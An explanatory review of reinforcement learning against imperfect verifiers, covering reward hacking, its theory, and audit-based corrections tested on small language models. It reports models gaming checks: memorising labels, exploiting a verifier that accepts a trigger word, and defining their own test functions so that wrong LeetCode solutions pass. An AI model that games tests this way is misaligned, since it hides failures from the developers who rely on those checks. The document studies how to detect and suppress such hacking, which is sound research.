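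## What do checks add when language models are trained against imperfect verifiers?

Developers now train many language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a mathematics or programming question, an automatic test called a verifier gives the answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The verifier may compare the final number with a known solution or run the model's code on a few test cases.

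Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based verifier produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers it rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers it accepted). A language model used as the verifier produced 33.6% false positives.

A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In reward hacking, training raises the average reward by producing more hacks while correctness falls. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were supposed to infer a general rule from examples but instead learned to list each example's label. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

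RLVR resembles a contextual bandit. The question is the context, each possible answer is an arm, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the observed reward is the verifier's score. The verifier distorts rewards in the same way throughout training, without any attacker. A check might be a human review or a much longer set of tests. One accurate check is enough to establish whether an answer is correct, but the model can write too many different answers to check them all.

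In the running example, corruption made arm B look better than arm A. Here a hack and a correct answer both have an observed reward of 1, so a learner cannot distinguish them by comparing observed rewards. Which one it ends up producing depends on how training changes their probabilities.

### Random errors

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, and often dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

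Suppose the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability FP and rejects each correct one with probability FN, regardless of the answer's content. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) showed that a learner that knows these rates can obtain unbiased rewards. In the standard correction, which also applies when users randomize their feedback, the learner subtracts FP from each observed reward and divides the result by 1 − FP − FN. If FP is 20% and FN is 10%, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0.

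If all questions have the same error rates, this correction hardly changes GRPO. Subtracting the group's average removes the false-positive term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the remaining scaling factor. Without that division, the correction acts like a larger training step.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues found in *Rate or Fate?* that learning slows when the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, stops when they add up to 1, and reverses when they exceed it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, random errors lowered the accuracy of two small models, and much more computing power did not close the gap.

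A few checks can be used to estimate the verifier's error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single false-positive rate and a single false-negative rate from a small calibration set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, then uses the verifier alone for the rest of the data. But the rates can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's chance of rejecting a wrong answer fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A learner that relied on the original rates would badly underestimate the number of false positives.

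The correction also assumes that the model cannot cause the errors. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* tested this on arithmetic tasks. Systematic false negatives had about the same effect as random noise, but systematic false positives could be far more harmful. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A low error rate before training is little reassurance, because the model may learn to produce the answers that the verifier gets wrong.

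Checks before training can give some warning of failure. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) trained models against seven kinds of degraded verifier and also scored every answer with an exact one. They could predict which type of failure a run would produce by auditing the verifier and measuring, in a short pilot, how often it gave the maximum reward.

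### When hacks take over

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when hacks become more common. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), which can fall while p, the average reward, rises if q rises enough.

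They model training as a continuous climb in the direction that raises p fastest. Let s(G), s(H) and s(N) be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Each shows how to change the model's parameters to make that group more likely. The hacked share grows exactly when

[s(H) − s(G)]·[s(G) − s(N)] + q·‖s(H) − s(G)‖² > 0

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. It increases as hacks become more common, because hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

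In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, where q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so q grows if it is above one half. If 20% of all answers are correct and 30% are hacks, q grows, but the share of all answers that are correct also rises because the model gives fewer rejected answers. If 10% are correct and 80% are hacks, the correct share falls.

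Moya and colleagues also simulated a contextual bandit in which the verifier initially accepts two thirds of answers. The table shows the initial values of the two terms and how correctness changes.

| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | Rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | Falls |

The case in the middle row would be the hardest to notice in practice, because early checks would show that training was working. The outcome also depends on the rejected answers. When Moya and colleagues changed only the rejected answers' features, so that leakage was −3 instead of −1, correctness rose throughout training even with an initial hacked share of 30%.

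### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues proved three limits on a developer's ability to find hacks by studying the training run more closely. They used pairs of worlds that look the same to the learner, as in the mirrored pair. They assumed that the record of the run contains every question, answer and verifier score, along with anything computed from them, such as gradients.

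No method can reliably detect hacks from this record, because the record would be the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were hacks. Any alarm would therefore go off equally often in both cases.

Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks does not reveal which ones. Swapping the correct answers with the hacks gives a second possible world, and the record is again the same in both. For any accepted answer, a method that labels it correct or wrong therefore has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two worlds.

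The swap also means that no correction based on the record alone can be certain to reduce hacks without harming correct answers, because a change in training that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. This applies to the common penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much the probability of a hack can change but not whether it rises or falls.

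These limits apply to guarantees that hold for any division of accepted answers into correct ones and hacks. A reviewer who understands the task can rule out many of these divisions by reading the answers. For example, a reviewer who sees that a program replaced its own tests knows that passing them isn't evidence that the program is correct.

### Projected audit correction

Checks provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues use them in a method called projected audit correction, which adds a second adjustment to each training step:

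1. The model writes several answers and the verifier scores them.
2. The learner checks each accepted answer with probability ρ and counts each hack it finds as 1/ρ hacks, as in the corrected estimate.
3. It estimates h, the gradient of the probability of a hack, from the checks, and g, the gradient of the probability of acceptance, from the verifier's scores.
4. It subtracts from h the part that points along g, leaving v.
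5. It takes the ordinary training step, then moves the parameters a distance λ‖v‖ in the direction opposite to v.

Because v is at right angles to g, a small move against v does not change the share of accepted answers, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers. Without step 4, much of it could go to rejected answers instead. In the three-answer example with 20% correct answers and 30% hacks, about 90% of the probability removed from hacks would go to the rejected answer and 10% to the correct one.

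The correction must also outweigh the ordinary step, which may make hacks more likely. With exact gradients, hacks become rarer if λ‖v‖² is greater than h·g, which in the example requires λ to be above about 2.2.

The theorem's most demanding assumption concerns coverage. The learner has a fixed set of checked answers, which must include every hack that the model has any chance of producing during training. If the correction also stays strong enough, the hacked share after time t is at most

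e^(−λκt)·q(0) + D/(4λκ)

where q(0) is the initial hacked share, D is the most that ordinary training pushes towards hacks, and κ measures the strength of the correction. The first term disappears over time. The second remains if ordinary training keeps favouring hacks.

A language model can write too many answers for anyone to check every possible hack in advance. Checking a smaller set of hacks can be enough if the changes that suppress them also suppress the others. Checking new answers at random, as in step 2, gives a correction that points in the right direction on average, as long as every accepted answer has a known, positive chance of being checked. If ρ is small, however, each hack found has a large weight, so a single correction is noisy and may point the wrong way.

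### The experiment on a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every question also included a hint with a correct last pair but at least one error before it, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer.

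The model first learned from examples of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. It then trained for 20 rounds, writing 320 answers in total. The table gives averages over five runs on new questions.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without checks | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted answer checked | 98.9% | 97.2% |
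| Projected correction, half checked | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter checked | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, every accepted answer checked | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter checked | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The verifier accepted answers from all the trained models at almost the same rate, so its scores would not show which model had learned the task. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 checks per run, compared with 293 for all of them.

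Projection made learning faster, but the version without it later caught up. When every accepted answer was checked, correctness on a separate set of questions after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

This test was favourable because the checks were always right and there was one obvious way to cheat. The model had also learned to solve the task before reinforcement learning began, so the correction only had to make it choose one known behaviour over another. A model that cannot yet solve the task would produce few correct answers to reinforce.

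### Larger models and fewer checks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested several ways of using checks on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. In one task, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to LeetCode programming problems and could pass by defining its own test function. The real tests served as checks. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers were hacks.

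Li and colleagues found that the choice of which answers to check matters. GRPO gives a hack the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16 answers, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, but only 0.56 if 12 answers pass. They therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers.

Li and colleagues also set the reward for a caught hack as far below that of an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass is above it. On LeetCode, a pass earns 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. Suppose that four of 16 answers pass and all four are hacks. If caught hacks earned the same reward as failures, all 16 rewards would be equal and every advantage would be 0, so training would not discourage the hacks. With the lower reward, training discourages them as strongly as it would have encouraged them without checks.

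The table shows the results of 40 training steps with a budget of 33% of passing answers. The versions with checks had three runs each.

| Groups checked | Hacks in the last ten steps | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| In random order | 36–52% | 2,450–2,710 |
| Fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,310–1,390 |

The better order needed fewer checks because the number of checks was a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed as the hacks disappeared. Checking 10% of passing answers in this order was too few and left hacks at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking 20% almost eliminated them.

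The size of the penalty mattered even when the learner checked every passing answer. When hacks received the same reward as ordinary failures, they still made up between 1% and 21% of answers late in training. With the larger penalty, they disappeared in all three runs. Clean rewards alone can fail here because some answers solve the problem correctly but also define their own tests. Rewarding these answers reinforces the habit of defining tests, which produces a hack whenever the solution is wrong.

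Reducing hacks did not always improve accuracy. On new LeetCode problems, accuracy was about the same whether the learner checked groups in random order or started with the groups with the fewest passes. On an arithmetic puzzle, starting with the fewest passes raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over random order in the one run that compared them. It also came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every passing answer, with 28% as many checks.

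Li and colleagues tested two unbiased corrections on the puzzle that, like the corrected estimate, give extra weight to the rewards they check. Both suppressed hacks, but accuracy on new puzzles was 6 to 12 points lower than with the better order. One of these methods has the same expected effect on a training step as checking every reward, which did not cause this loss. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to noise and to how the method chose its checks.

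Projected audit correction failed on the same puzzle. The original version ruined the model in one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer. Hacks then rose to 65% of answers, compared with 15% without projection. These results come from single runs of a modified method, but they don't support using projection on larger models. The ordinary step still rewards hacks, and projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that step.

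Checks can also support training when there is no separate verifier. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and logic questions, using the model's most common answer as the presumed solution. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed as the model reinforced its own mistakes. Their method, CARE, obtains the true solution for 20% of questions. It chooses them with a small classifier trained to predict where the most common answer is wrong and where correcting it would change the advantages most. It keeps the presumed solutions that seem reliable and drops the remaining questions. The results came much closer to those of training with every true solution, whereas choosing the same number of questions at random did not prevent the collapse.

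Li and colleagues tried a similar rule on their puzzle, using the true labels to choose what to check. It matched their own method with 648 checks instead of 1,403. A real learner would have to predict those labels, so this result shows how much selection could still improve.

All of these results depend on accurate checks. In both of Li and colleagues' tasks, the checks were reliable and practical to run on every answer. The training runs were also short, so hacking might have returned later. If the stronger test missed some errors too, training could push the model towards wrong answers that pass both tests.
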